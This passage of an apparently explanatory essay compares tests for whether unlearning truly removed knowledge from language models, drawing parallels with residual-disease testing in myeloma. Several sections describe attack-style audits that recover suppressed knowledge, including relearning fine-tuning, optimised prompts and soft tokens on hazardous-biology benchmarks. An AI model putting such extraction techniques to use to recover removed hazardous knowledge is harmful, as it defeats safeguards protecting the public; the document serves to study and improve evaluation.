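They also introduced a measure of their own, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which looks for knowledge inside the model. It requires the original model, the retrained reference and the unlearned model. The tester gives the original model a question with its correct answer, replaces the activations at one layer with those of the retrained reference, and records how far the log-probability of the answer drops. A large drop shows that the original model holds knowledge at that layer which the reference lacks. The tester then repeats the step with activations from the unlearned model. If the drop is just as large, the knowledge is gone from that layer. If there is hardly any drop, the original model can still read the answer from the unlearned model's activations. The score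 for each layer is

(drop with the unlearned model) / (drop with the retrained reference)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. UDS averages this over layers and questions and gives more weight to layers where the reference caused a larger drop. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the reference.

UDS came first with 0.951. The logit lens, which passes a model's intermediate activations straight to its output layer to see which words they make most likely, came second with 0.902, and extraction strength came third with 0.875. CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two models' activations, came last with 0.051 because even brief further training changes that geometry. UDS had a faithfulness of 0.971, which means that it put about 26 of the 900 possible pairs of control models in the wrong order. UDS's designers also created the new formula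 and ran the comparison, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to a seven-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text. The table gives overall scores for selected measures from the three comparisons, with faithfulness in brackets.

| Measure | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
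|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | – | 0.95 (0.97) | – |
| Extraction strength | 0.85 (0.92) | 0.88 (0.89) | – |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 (0.95) | 0.54 (0.95) | 0.90 (0.81) |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.72 (0.82) | 0.79 (0.82) | 0.89 (0.92) |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.46 (0.72) | 0.92 (0.87) |
| Phrase overlap (BLEU) | – | – | 0.95 (0.91) |
| Membership inference (Min-K++) | 0.61 (0.81) | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.49 (0.59) |

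Word overlap was among the weaker measures for Lee and colleagues but second best for Chen and colleagues. On the image-and-text model, a statistical comparison with the retrained reference was the most faithful measure, at 0.991, but lower robustness reduced its overall score to 0.89. The two studies used different models, data and formulas, so it is unclear which difference reversed the ranking. Their results do show that a measure validated in one setting needs validating again in another.

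Faithfulness also leaves the limit of detection unknown, because the control models had learned either the whole forget set or none of it. Lee's team came closest to testing a graded series of doses in a further check on UDS, which used models that had missed 10% or 50% of the forget set. The scores were 0.153 and 0.496 for one-billion-parameter models, and 0.101 and 0.455 for eight-billion-parameter models, so UDS roughly tracked the share of facts that a model lacked. But even the models that had missed the most had still learned half of the forget set, whereas the myeloma team tested its assay at the trace level it was meant to detect.

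### A retrained reference that seemed not to have forgotten

A retrained reference is the closest available negative control for an unlearned model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that testers should compare the unlearned model with this reference, including its internal representations, because recoverable traces can remain there even when the model's answers show no sign of the removed knowledge. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) used the reference to check the test before they judged any unlearned model.

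They examined a common use of membership inference. The tester scores how familiar each deleted document is to the model, does the same for documents the model has never seen, and calculates the AUC between the two sets. An AUC near 0.5 means the scores cannot distinguish the two sets, and testers often take this as a sign that the model has forgotten the deleted documents.

Gulati and Wunder gave two small models further training on 1,000 documents, 200 of which they later wanted to delete. For each model, they also made a retrained reference by giving the same starting model further training on only the other 800, so the test should have given about 0.5 for the references. They set a "reference gate", which allowed them to use the comparison to judge unlearning methods only if the average over three training runs fell between 0.45 and 0.55.

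With a collection of scientific abstracts, the reference models scored 0.474 and 0.473 and passed. With a collection of book excerpts, they scored 0.122 and 0.257. The models had never trained on the documents, but the usual interpretation of these lower scores is that they had failed to forget them.

The fault lay in the comparison documents. Other researchers had built the book collection to test whether a text was in a model's original training data. The deleted excerpts all came from books that probably were in that data, and the comparison excerpts came from books that probably were not, so the test was partly measuring the difference between the two groups of books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison excerpts with unused ones from the same pool as the deleted excerpts, the reference moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the results and for only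 one of the two models, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it. A simpler check, running the same comparison before the extra training, would have missed the problem because it gave about 0.46. The mismatch appeared only after the models had trained on the 800 retained documents.

### No tested method passed the full audit

Passing the gate shows only that a comparison is usable. A badly damaged model can also score 0.5, because all documents look equally strange to it. Gulati and Wunder therefore required an unlearned model to meet three conditions at once:

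- Its membership score had to lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, had to rise on the deleted documents by at least half as much as retraining would raise it. On the retained documents, its loss could change by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, could be at most 10% worse on retained documents and on separate test documents.

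For the condition on loss, they expressed every change as a fraction of the change caused by retraining:

shift(P) = [L(unlearned, P) − L(original, P)] / [L(retrained, F) − L(original, F)]

Here L is the average loss, F the deleted documents, and P either the deleted or the retained ones. A shift of 1 on the deleted documents matches retraining. To measure the shift without any deletion, the researchers repeated the original training with different random choices and got almost exactly zero. Training the original model on some new documents gave a shift of 0.13 with the abstracts and 0.06 with the books, so a small shift is not evidence of unlearning.

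On the abstracts, the retrained reference for the one-billion-parameter model met every condition in all three runs, but no tested setting of three common unlearning methods did. With one method, gradient ascent, weak settings changed the model too little and strong ones damaged it. Four of the seven strengths in one series had average membership scores inside the accepted band, so a tester who looked only at that score would have called them successes. However, all four had ruined the model, raising its average perplexity on retained documents by a factor of about 13 at the mildest setting and about 49 million at the worst.

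Averages could also mislead. At one further setting, the averages over three runs met the conditions on loss and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both, and none met the condition on membership. Gulati and Wunder therefore judged each model separately and called a setting inconclusive when its runs disagreed. Their result covers the settings they tried on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and they do not claim that the methods fail in general.

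### A certificate that the reference could not earn

Yang and Yeung ran a similar trial of their own tests. They trained nine small models from five families with five random seeds each, for 45 settings in total. Each setting had a model that knew the invented facts and a retrained reference model that did not. They screened the models with the ranking test that compares a model's familiarity with forgotten facts to its familiarity with facts that no model had learned. For this trial, they asked about the facts in wordings they had set aside and used only once.

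The screen rejected the model that knew the facts in all 45 settings and accepted the retrained reference in 44. An earlier check with other wordings had accepted the reference in 43. Even with no misses in 45 settings, the screen's true miss rate could be as high as 6.4%, or 28% if the five versions of each model count as a single observation. A model built to hide its answers could also pass, so the screen is useful only for models produced by ordinary unlearning methods.

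Yang and Yeung had also planned a stricter certificate with two fixed thresholds. To earn it, a model had to pass the screen, have an error of no more than 0.5 nats on the facts it was meant to keep, and come within 0.5 nats of the original model's behaviour after relearning the forgotten facts. Only three of the 820 candidate models earned the certificate. But the retrained reference earned it in only one of the 45 settings, so the low count is not clear evidence that the unlearning methods failed.

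The certificate's thresholds were at fault, because neither the original model nor the reference could usually meet them. The original model, which had learned the retained facts and lost nothing, failed the 0.5-nat limit on those facts in 41 settings. Its median error was 1.2 nats, because models of this size did not memorise the facts any better. It also failed its own round trip in 31 settings, because further training on facts it already knew changed its behaviour by more than 0.5 nats. Longer training changed it further.

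The researchers retrained the reference three times for one model in each family, and the scores for individual facts often differed between versions. The 90th percentile of these differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, depending on the family. Yang and Yeung then reset the thresholds around the reference's actual performance and used this variation as the tolerance, so a noisier reference made the test easier to pass. Under the new rules, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 settings. But 29 of the 38 came from the family whose references varied most, and only four passed when the smallest family tolerance was applied to all.

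Even a direct comparison with the reference can mislead if the tester's questions reuse wordings from training or unlearning. Many candidates looked close to the reference on those wordings, but on new wordings they still favoured the forgotten answers by an average of 2.8 nats over the never-learned level, a factor of about 17 in probability.

### Lower bounds on leakage

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, called certified unlearning. Let U be the model that the method produces and R a reference model trained without the deleted data. The guarantee is that for every set S of possible models,

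Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with U and R exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. With δ at zero, an ε of 0.1 allows any outcome to be about 10% more likely under one model than under the other, and an ε of 10 allows it to be about 22,000 times more likely.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested such guarantees by experiment. In each run, they picked half of a set of data batches at random, trained a model with them and then unlearned them. An automated auditor examined the unlearned model and guessed which batches had been in the training data. If the unlearning were perfect, half of the guesses would be right on average. Any given ε limits how far above half the auditor's accuracy can plausibly rise. If the accuracy exceeds that limit, the true ε must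 be higher, and the audit reports the lowest value consistent with the guesses at 95% confidence.

This is a lower bound on leakage, so a high value can refute a guarantee. A value of zero does not confirm one, because a better auditor might have guessed more. An auditor's guesses are not a random sample of all possible attacks, so unlike the marrow calculation, they cannot give an upper limit.

The audit did catch a guarantee that no longer applied. One method's proof requires a convex loss function, roughly one with a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks do not meet that condition. When the researchers used the method on a small image classifier, the lower bound on ε was 142.5, higher than for any method without a proof. Methods whose proofs covered the classifier had low bounds, consistent with their guarantees. The bounds also depended on the data. Gradient ascent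 on the deleted examples, a method with no guarantee, had a bound of about 80 on images and only 0.17 on a small model of Shakespeare's text.

The low bounds are harder to interpret. For one certified method, the bound stayed near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues loosened the guarantee to an ε of 100,000, which permits almost any amount of leakage. Either the method unlearns far better than its proof guarantees or the auditor is insensitive. To investigate, they turned to two simple problems in which they could analyse the unlearning method exactly. For a guaranteed ε of 5, the lower bounds were 0.29 and 1.45, closer to the guaranteed value but still well below it. Their most sensitive auditor for these problems could not report an ε above about 10.2, even with 200,000 test runs.

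Yang and Yeung say that guarantees of this kind do not carry over to language models whose weights can all change during training. For dangerous knowledge in such a model, there is usually no certificate of removal to audit.

### Planted facts and missing references

The control models in these studies had at most eight billion parameters, and most had fewer than two billion. They also learned the target knowledge late, as a well-defined set of invented authors, made-up facts or known documents. A large model learns hazardous knowledge from many overlapping sources during its main training, and can infer some of it from ordinary science. No study has established that a measure that finds planted facts will find this kind of knowledge equally well.

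Yang and Yeung's results on TOFU show how a validated screen can fail when a model can infer the answers. TOFU's answers are partly predictable from their style, so even the retrained reference gave the forgotten answers a log-probability at least six nats higher than the answers to entirely new questions. An unlearned model could match the level for new questions only by giving the forgotten answers a lower probability than the reference did, and the screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. Virology is likely to cause the same difficulty, because a developer wants to keep the general biology from which a model can infer some of the hazardous details.

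Developers of the largest models also rarely have a retrained reference. Lee and colleagues found that UDS works without one if the tester only wants to compare unlearned models. The ranking of their 150 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But the score loses its scale from 0 to 1, because the reference defines full erasure. A developer can then say which of two methods removed more knowledge, but has no calibrated level at which to call it gone. Gulati and Wunder's audit is similarly limited, because it depends on knowing exactly which documents went into training, and nobody outside the developer knows that for a model's original training data.

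In the myeloma study, the known dose was in the same tube as the patient's DNA, so each negative result came with evidence that the test had worked on that sample. A developer who applies one of these measures to a frontier model, however, has to rely on a calibration that other people did on different, much smaller models.

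## Tests that report knowledge the model did not have

A test can also indicate a remnant that does not exist. Specificity is the share of patients without cancer, or models without the dangerous knowledge, that a test correctly clears, and attempts to raise sensitivity often lower it. A laboratory can require fewer abnormal readings before it reports cancer, and a tester can question a model more often or train it for longer. These changes reveal smaller remnants, but they also make it more likely that noise, lucky guesses or the test's own side effects will be mistaken for a remnant.

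A positive result multiplies the odds that the target is present by

sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Suppose a test is positive for 95% of the models that hold the knowledge and 5% of those that do not. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a model holds the knowledge by 19. If a more forceful version of the test raises those rates to 99% and 50%, it misses fewer models that hold the knowledge, but a positive result only about doubles the odds.

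A test that wrongly shows that knowledge remains can lead a developer to abandon an unlearning method that worked, or to apply it so heavily that it damages the model. Such errors can also mislead the whole field about what unlearning can achieve. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that most evaluations find unlearning ineffective, and argue that some tests teach the model part of the knowledge they then detect.

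### False positives in myeloma blood tests

Daratumumab, a common myeloma drug, is itself an antibody. The standard blood tests for M-protein separate the proteins in a sample into bands, and the drug can produce a band that looks like the patient's M-protein. Tartaglione and colleagues explain that this can confuse assessments of how well treatment has worked, because a patient whose own M-protein has gone may seem to have some left.

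Mass spectrometry detects M-protein at much lower levels and can still distinguish it from the drug by differences in the antibody's sequence or attached sugars. A test can therefore be both more sensitive and more specific if it measures a more distinctive feature.

Blood tests that search for mutations can mistake DNA from blood-forming cells for tumour DNA, because some of these cells acquire mutations and multiply as people age. Doctors call this clonal haematopoiesis. Tests that look for the antibody gene rearrangement of the patient's cancer avoid this error. One commercial version, clonoSEQ, also compares each candidate sequence with a database of known rearrangements and scores how likely it is to occur in healthy people. A sequence that many healthy people carry would be a poor marker even if the laboratory could count it accurately.

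### Tests that supply the answer

Testing a language model can itself produce a misleading signal, because further training and specially constructed prompts put information into the model. The misleading daratumumab band, by contrast, comes from the treatment.

Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, so it could not have learned about the benchmark's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on questions they had held back improved significantly. The researchers had expected no improvement, since they regarded the questions as being about different people, and they attribute the improvement to accidental regularities in the benchmark. If the model had undergone unlearning, a tester could easily have mistaken the same improvement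 for recovered knowledge. The experiment does not identify what the model learned. It may have learned how the correct options tend to be worded, or just how to answer questions in this format.

In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter model that had not gone through unlearning scored 39.9% on WMDP's biology questions, and 53.8% when the researchers put optimised text in front of each question. They had used the test's answers to help produce the text, and they conclude that a prompt can carry knowledge of the forget set into a model.

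They also estimated how much information a prompt could carry. Identifying the right option out of four takes two bits. In an earlier study by other researchers, an optimised prompt had raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions. That many correct answers amount to roughly 1,430 bits, and the prompt could hold slightly more, about 1,500.

This calculation shows only that the answers would have fitted. The earlier team had optimised its prompt on fewer than ten questions, and those questions could not have revealed the answers to all the others unless the questions share regularities like those in TOFU. The model also still had all its original knowledge, so the rise from 39.9% to 53.8% may have happened because the added text helped it use some of that knowledge.

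A control with material that a model has never learned gives a clearer answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined a test that adds "soft tokens" to a question. These are numerical inputs, not necessarily matching any word, that the tester adjusts until the model produces a chosen answer. The fewer soft tokens it takes, the more accessible the knowledge is supposed to be. On TOFU, one model needed an average of 3.07 soft tokens if it had never learned about the fictional authors and 2.95 if it had. Seven unlearned versions needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the results varied so much that the comparison could have missed a modest one.

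The researchers then used the same test on random strings of characters. One soft token was enough to make a model produce 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. No model could have learned these strings beforehand, so the information must have come from the soft tokens. When a test succeeds whether or not the model has the knowledge, a positive result does not change the odds that the knowledge was removed. Even so, the researchers note that most of the unlearning methods fail when a tester simply rephrases the questions.

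### The same knowledge in different answer formats

A test can also improve a model's performance in one answer format without revealing knowledge that the model can use in another. With one optimised prompt, Feng and colleagues recorded 53.9% on the WMDP biology questions when they took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer, but 26.3% when they judged what the model wrote. In relearning tests, unlearned models likewise tended to regain their original accuracy on letters, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly after unlearning with NPO.

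The team also tried a measure of memorisation called the adversarial compression ratio:

(length of the target text) / (length of the shortest prompt that produces it)

This measure accounts for what the tester supplies, since a short prompt that produces a much longer text is unlikely to have supplied all of it. But here too the result depended on the answer format. The researchers compared an original model with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO, and counted how often a sufficiently short prompt produced the right answer. Both methods lowered the success rate slightly when the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, and a great deal when it had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write the answer, RMU lowered the rate but NPO raised it above the original model's. Unlearning should not add knowledge, so the increase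 probably reflects the test.

These experiments covered only a few unlearning methods and standard academic benchmarks. They establish that such errors happen, but not how often.

### Leaks that a retrained model also produces

Repeated sampling gives a model more chances to guess a fact it does not know, although it adds no information to the model. A model that guesses correctly in 2% of its answers has a 92% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 128 independent answers.

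The paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues that proposed the leak@k score, which rates the most revealing of k answers, contains an example of this. A question about a news article asks for the new number of bus route 666, which is 669. The reference model, retrained without the article, produced unrelated text under greedy decoding, but at least one of its 64 randomly sampled answers gave 669. It may well have guessed, since the question contains the old number. Three unlearned models also gave 669 within 64 answers, and without the reference model for comparison, each of those results would look like a leak.

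On TOFU, the reference scored 0.169 with one answer and 0.622 with the worst of 128 answers. The table shows how far the other models' scores were above or below the reference's.

| Model | 1 answer | Worst of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.119 | +0.264 |
| GradDiff | +0.092 | +0.213 |
| NPO | +0.037 | +0.123 |
| BLUR-NPO | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| LoUK | −0.120 | −0.020 |
| RULE | −0.168 | −0.581 |

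A model that had never learned about the authors would get most of NPO's score of 0.745 with 128 answers, so the score makes NPO's failure look more complete than it was. NPO removed about half of the original model's excess over the reference, and GradDiff removed about a fifth. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less than the reference, so their average scores are no evidence of residual knowledge.

A score far below the reference, like RULE's, means that the model avoids correct answers that a model never taught the material would sometimes guess. A developer may want that for dangerous facts, but it is a form of suppression and does not mean that more knowledge is gone.

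Averages can also hide real leaks. One TOFU question is about the field an invented author's books focus on, and the correct answer is leadership. The reference model's worst answer out of 128 was psychology, while BLUR-NPO gave the correct field. BLUR-NPO revealed a fact that the reference model did not, even though its average score was lower. Comparing the two models question by question would catch these leaks, although one lucky guess could still look like a leak.

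TOFU and MUSE include reference models retrained without the data to be forgotten, but WMDP does not. When repeated sampling draws more hazardous answers from an unlearned model, WMDP therefore has no measured baseline for how many a model never trained on the hazardous material would have given.

### Controls for relearning tests

Relearning tests need the same baseline. Xu and colleagues recommend making the same changes to the reference model as to the unlearned one, and starting each test from the same saved version of the model so that changes made in one test do not affect the next.

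In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) report figures for such a comparison on TOFU. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when the tester has to supply less of the answer. The retrained reference for a one-billion-parameter model started at 0.064. After three kinds of further training, two of which included the forgotten facts, it scored between 0.063 and 0.081. A model unlearned with RMU started at 0.105 and rose to between 0.412 and 0.742. Judging by the reference's rise, new learning can account for at most about 5% of that recovery.

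For a three-billion-parameter model, new learning could explain a larger share of the recovery in one case, about a quarter. Training on the forgotten facts alone raised the reference by 0.022 and the RMU model by 0.085. With the training that had the largest effect, new learning could explain only about 3% of the recovery.

These results fit the finding that a model can improve on held-out questions without ever being taught the knowledge. A model can raise its multiple-choice accuracy by learning the format or style of the answers, but it scores well on extraction strength only if it continues the answer word for word. This stricter measure produces fewer false positives but misses knowledge that the model would express in other words.

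A further control separates the subject of the training material from its format. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used models that had unlearned the full names of some TOFU authors. They trained some of the models on other questions about the same authors, and the rest on questions asking for the full names of different authors. Only an exact full name counted as recovery. Training on the full-name questions recovered more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested. In one comparison, training on other questions about the same authors recovered none.

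Training on questions about different authors recovered the forgotten names more effectively than training on questions about the same authors, even though only the second set contained those names. Simple re-teaching is therefore an unlikely explanation. The researchers found that unlearning had suppressed the standard phrasing around a name more than the name itself. Further training in the same format restored the phrasing and, with it, the name.

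The team also re-examined an earlier benchmark whose results had suggested that recovery depends on how closely the training material matches the forgotten subject. Some models had received more training than others because the sets of material differed in size. When the researchers equalised the training, most of the difference in recovery disappeared. On a benchmark about the Harry Potter books, even meaningless filler text produced about as much recovery as text about Harry Potter. Filler cannot teach a model the plot, but the score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so part of the apparent recovery could be a return of ordinary phrasing. The researchers also reported the highest score reached at any step of training. This makes a brief recovery harder to miss, but a chance peak can also pass for recovery unless a reference is scored the same way.

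### What stricter rules cost in sensitivity

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for evaluations. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and they suggest that testers work within a stated "injection budget". The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing, and that testers should report leakage separately for each format.

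A tight limit on how much knowledge a test may inject into the model would rule out many of the strongest tests. The researchers describe further training as setting an upper bound on what other attacks can recover. If a tester severely limits that training, some models with suppressed knowledge will pass, and an attacker who has the weights can ignore the limit. Running the full test on a reference model as well preserves more of the test's sensitivity, because the tester can subtract what the test taught. The researchers also recommend using memorisation measures for comparison. A positive result is strong evidence that the information is present, but a negative result is inconclusive because a model can know a fact without having memorised a particular text.

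Testing more formats generally raises sensitivity, but each one can also produce a false alarm. If a tester uses ten independent formats and each wrongly flags 5% of models that lack the knowledge, about 40% of those models will fail at least one. But a tester who covers only the uses the developer expects may miss knowledge that comes out in a format nobody planned for.

A developer without a retrained reference model can still run the test on invented facts or random strings. If the test "recovers" those too, its other positive results are unreliable. Passing this check does not show how much real biology a model could infer or guess without having been taught it.

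## Running several kinds of test on the same patient or model

A second test can find disease, or knowledge, that the first one missed, so two negative results are more reassuring than one. The second result adds less reassurance if both tests tend to miss the same things. For example, running the same assay twice on one marrow sample protects against a counting error, but doesn't help if the needle drew that sample from a healthy patch.

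### Agreement between flow cytometry and sequencing

Tartaglione and colleagues report that flow cytometry and sequencing often agree in more than 85% of cases when laboratories run both on the same marrow at a cut-off of one cancer cell in 100,000. In *Comparison of next-generation sequencing (NGS) and next-generation flow (NGF)* (2020), Medina, Puig and colleagues used both methods on 106 myeloma patients three months after a stem cell transplant, then followed them for a median of 39.5 months.

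| Result | Patients | Disease later progressed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on both | 43 | 23 |
| Positive by sequencing only | 10 | 1 |
| Positive by flow cytometry only | 5 | 2 |
| Negative on both | 48 | 5 |

The methods agreed in 91 patients, or 86%, but some agreement would be expected by chance. Each method cleared about half of the patients, and two unrelated tests that did so would agree about half the time.

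Nine of the 15 disagreements involved less than one cancer cell in 100,000. The laboratories also tested separate draws of marrow and different numbers of cells, with a median of about 211,000 for sequencing and 9.2 million for flow cytometry. If one cell in 100,000 is cancerous, 12% of samples with 211,000 cells contain no cancer cells.

Laboratories can also disagree when they use the same method. Oliva, Martello and colleagues (2026), in *Next Generation Flow and Next Generation Sequencing for Measurable Residual Disease Assessment*, sent marrow from 12 patients to seven Italian laboratories that all followed the same flow cytometry protocol. Ten samples were usable, and the laboratories agreed unanimously on eight. In an earlier round, four laboratories analysed identical data files from six patients and disagreed on two. Four other laboratories, which used sequencing on prepared samples,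 agreed on 81% of results in one round and 91% in the next. Some of the disagreement between flow cytometry and sequencing is therefore ordinary variation that repeating either test would also produce.

In other cases the two tests may have different targets. *Minimal Residual Disease Detection by Next-Generation Sequencing in Multiple Myeloma* (Yao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared sequencing with an older DNA test, quantitative PCR, on 27 follow-up samples. The results matched in 25. In one of the other two, PCR found disease and sequencing did not, even though sequencing had a detection limit five times lower. At diagnosis, the two methods had picked out different antibody gene sequences as the marker of this patient's cancer, so they may have been looking for different targets in the follow-up sample.

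### Disease in the marrow but not in the blood

Blood tests disagree with marrow tests more often. In 8–21% of patients, they miss residual disease that a marrow test finds. Tartaglione and colleagues think it can be misleading to call these results false negatives, as doctors usually do. A blood test can measure the blood correctly and still disagree with the marrow test, because the amount of disease in each place depends on how much cancer remains, where it sits, how readily the cells enter the bloodstream and how long their antibody lasts there.

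A tumour in soft tissue can also grow while the marrow is clear, and multi-region sequencing has found, in bone lesions, high-risk groups of cells that were absent from the usual sampling site in the hip. In one patient, tumour DNA in the blood rose as tumours outside the marrow grew, while the disease in the marrow was responding to treatment. The international criteria therefore include a category that requires both a negative marrow test and a clear scan by PET/CT, a method that shows metabolically active tumours anywhere in the body.

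Close agreement with marrow results is therefore a poor reason to choose a blood test. *Final analysis of a phase II trial of daratumumab, carfilzomib, lenalidomide* reports on a trial that treated 42 patients and compared two kinds of blood mass spectrometry with marrow sequencing. The EXENT system agreed closely with sequencing, while liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which is more sensitive, agreed less. LC-MS may have detected disease that the marrow sample missed, or it may have picked up antibody still circulating after the cells that made it had died. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following the patients, but not by comparing the blood results with the marrow.

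### Light-chain escape

Sometimes a particular assay can't detect a relapse, however sensitive it is. An antibody consists of two heavy and two light protein chains, and most myelomas release whole antibodies along with some spare light chains. A patient can have several related groups of cancer cells, one of which makes only light chains. If treatment kills the cells that make whole antibodies but spares that group, the cancer can return with rising light chains and no matching rise in the original M-protein. Doctors call this light-chain escape.

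A mass spectrometry test that tracks a fragment of the patient's heavy chain will miss such a relapse, even with a detection limit a thousand times lower, because the growing cells do not make that chain. A test for the light chain can detect it quickly, since free light chains have a half-life of two to six hours in people with healthy kidneys.

The marrow tests depend much less on what the cells release. Flow cytometry recognises the cells by their markers, and the standard protocol also checks for the light chain inside them. Sequencing usually works too, because the escaping cells tend to inherit the antibody gene rearrangement identified at diagnosis. But if they have lost the heavy-chain gene, a laboratory that tracks only that gene may underestimate the disease. Tracking a light-chain gene as well reduces this risk. If the cells stop releasing antibody altogether, blood mass spectrometry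 loses most of its value, and doctors have to rely on marrow tests and scans.

Tartaglione and colleagues derive most of these predictions from how the assays work, because few studies have directly compared the three techniques in such relapses. The reasoning still helps in choosing a pair of tests. Two heavy-chain assays would both miss light-chain escape, but a heavy-chain assay paired with a marrow test would probably detect it.

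### Patients who are negative in both blood and marrow

Derman, Stefka and colleagues (2021), in *Measurable residual disease assessed by mass spectrometry in peripheral blood*, give relapses among marrow-negative patients as a reason to add a blood test. The most encouraging result comes from a pooled analysis, described by Tartaglione and colleagues, of patients whose treatment included the drug carfilzomib. Among those who tested negative both by LC-MS in the blood and by marrow sequencing with a sensitivity of one cell in a million, an estimated 89% were alive after five years without their disease having progressed.

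The figure does not show how much the blood test added, because patients with a negative marrow test alone also tend to do well. In Medina and colleagues' study, three-year progression-free survival was 88.7% in patients negative by sequencing, 91.4% in those negative by flow cytometry and 91.7% in those negative by both, so adding sequencing to a negative flow result hardly changed the outlook. Both tests used marrow, so a blood test might add more, but showing this would require comparing patients negative on both the blood and marrow tests with patients negative on the marrow test alone.

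No multicentre prospective trial has validated the double-negative standard. The evidence comes mainly from stored samples and reanalyses of trials designed for another purpose. Tartaglione and colleagues would confine the standard to clinical trials for now. Oliva and colleagues similarly note, for pairs of marrow tests, that no prospective study in routine care has followed patients with repeated flow and molecular tests.

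### Four kinds of evidence about a model

Tests for residual knowledge in language models also measure different things: the option a model prefers in a multiple-choice test, the text it writes, its internal activations, or its response to further training. Each test can miss knowledge that another would find.

An early demonstration used "Who's Harry Potter", a model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. They measured success with a "Familiarity" score, a stronger AI model's rating of how well the unlearned model could continue passages about the Harry Potter world. The score was 77% lower than the original model's.

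*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined the same model in eight further ways. Four of these kept the Familiarity score but changed the conditions, for example by using other languages or adversarial prompts. The unlearned model still scored lower than the original in all four, although some conditions narrowed the gap. On trivia questions, however, the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and slightly better when writing a short one. Internal-state probes could predict the right answer to easy questions equally well from either model.

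Lynch's team suspected that Familiarity favoured this unlearning method. A model needs to use Harry Potter terms to get a high score, and the method had trained the model to replace those terms with generic ones. Changing the language or the prompt did not fix this weakness, so four additional tests with the same scoring rule were less informative than one with a different rule.

### Multiple-choice scores and free text

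The same problem affects WMDP, the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027, first released in October 2025), Fan, Wang and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to one eight-billion-parameter model and tested its biology knowledge in both formats. A separate language model judged whether each free-text answer implied the correct one. The table gives the share that did for six of the methods.

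| Method | What the training does | Answers implying the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% |
| NPO | Pushes predictions away from the original model's | 2% |
| IDK+AP | Teaches the model to say that it does not know | 7% |
| RMU | Disrupts internal activations | 16% |
| RR | Disrupts internal activations | 18% |
| DPO | Teaches the model to prefer a refusal | 24% |
| ELM | Imitates a model that plays a novice | 38% |

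NPO and RMU scored 28% and 27% on multiple choice, so close to the 25% expected from guessing that a developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that both had worked. But about one in six free-text answers from the RMU model still contained the correct information. The methods also ranked differently in the two formats. Those that teach refusal did worse than the others on multiple choice, but one of them, IDK+AP, revealed less than RMU in free text. Two other automated judges gave different percentages (between 31% and 40% for ELM) but the same broad pattern.

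NPO's 2% is not clear evidence of removal either. Fan and colleagues found that the model wrote malformed text, including an answer that repeated one meaningless fragment, even though they had shown it two examples of the format they wanted. NPO had made all four answer letters very unlikely, while RMU had mostly changed their order of likelihood. The NPO model also scored 46% on a general knowledge test, against 60% for RMU. A model that cannot write a coherent sentence will pass any test that looks for hazardous sentences. Free text may therefore overstate NPO's success, as multiple choice overstated RMU's, so a free-text test needs a check that the model can still write about other subjects.

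### Traces in internal activations

Several studies in 2026 looked inside models whose outputs suggested that unlearning had worked. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, applied five methods to three models with seven to nine billion parameters, using the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to predict whether a question belonged to the forget set, and another on the unlearned model's activations. The two classifiers had to make matching predictions, so they could rely only on information present in both models. The measure of what remains is

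I = H − L

where H is the uncertainty about whether a question belongs to the forget set, in bits, and L is the average uncertainty left after the two classifiers have made their predictions. The question has a yes-or-no answer, so the maximum is one bit.

Retrained references scored 0.002 or 0.003 bits. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forgotten text badly, left between 0.39 and 0.45 bits. RMU left the least, between 0.07 and 0.09, but still more than 20 times the reference level. Output scores did not reflect all of these differences. On one model, NPO and a variant called SimNPO both scored 0.73 for how closely their outputs matched the reference's, but NPO left 0.23 bits and SimNPO 0.13. A perfect match would have scored 1, so the outputs also differed from the reference's.

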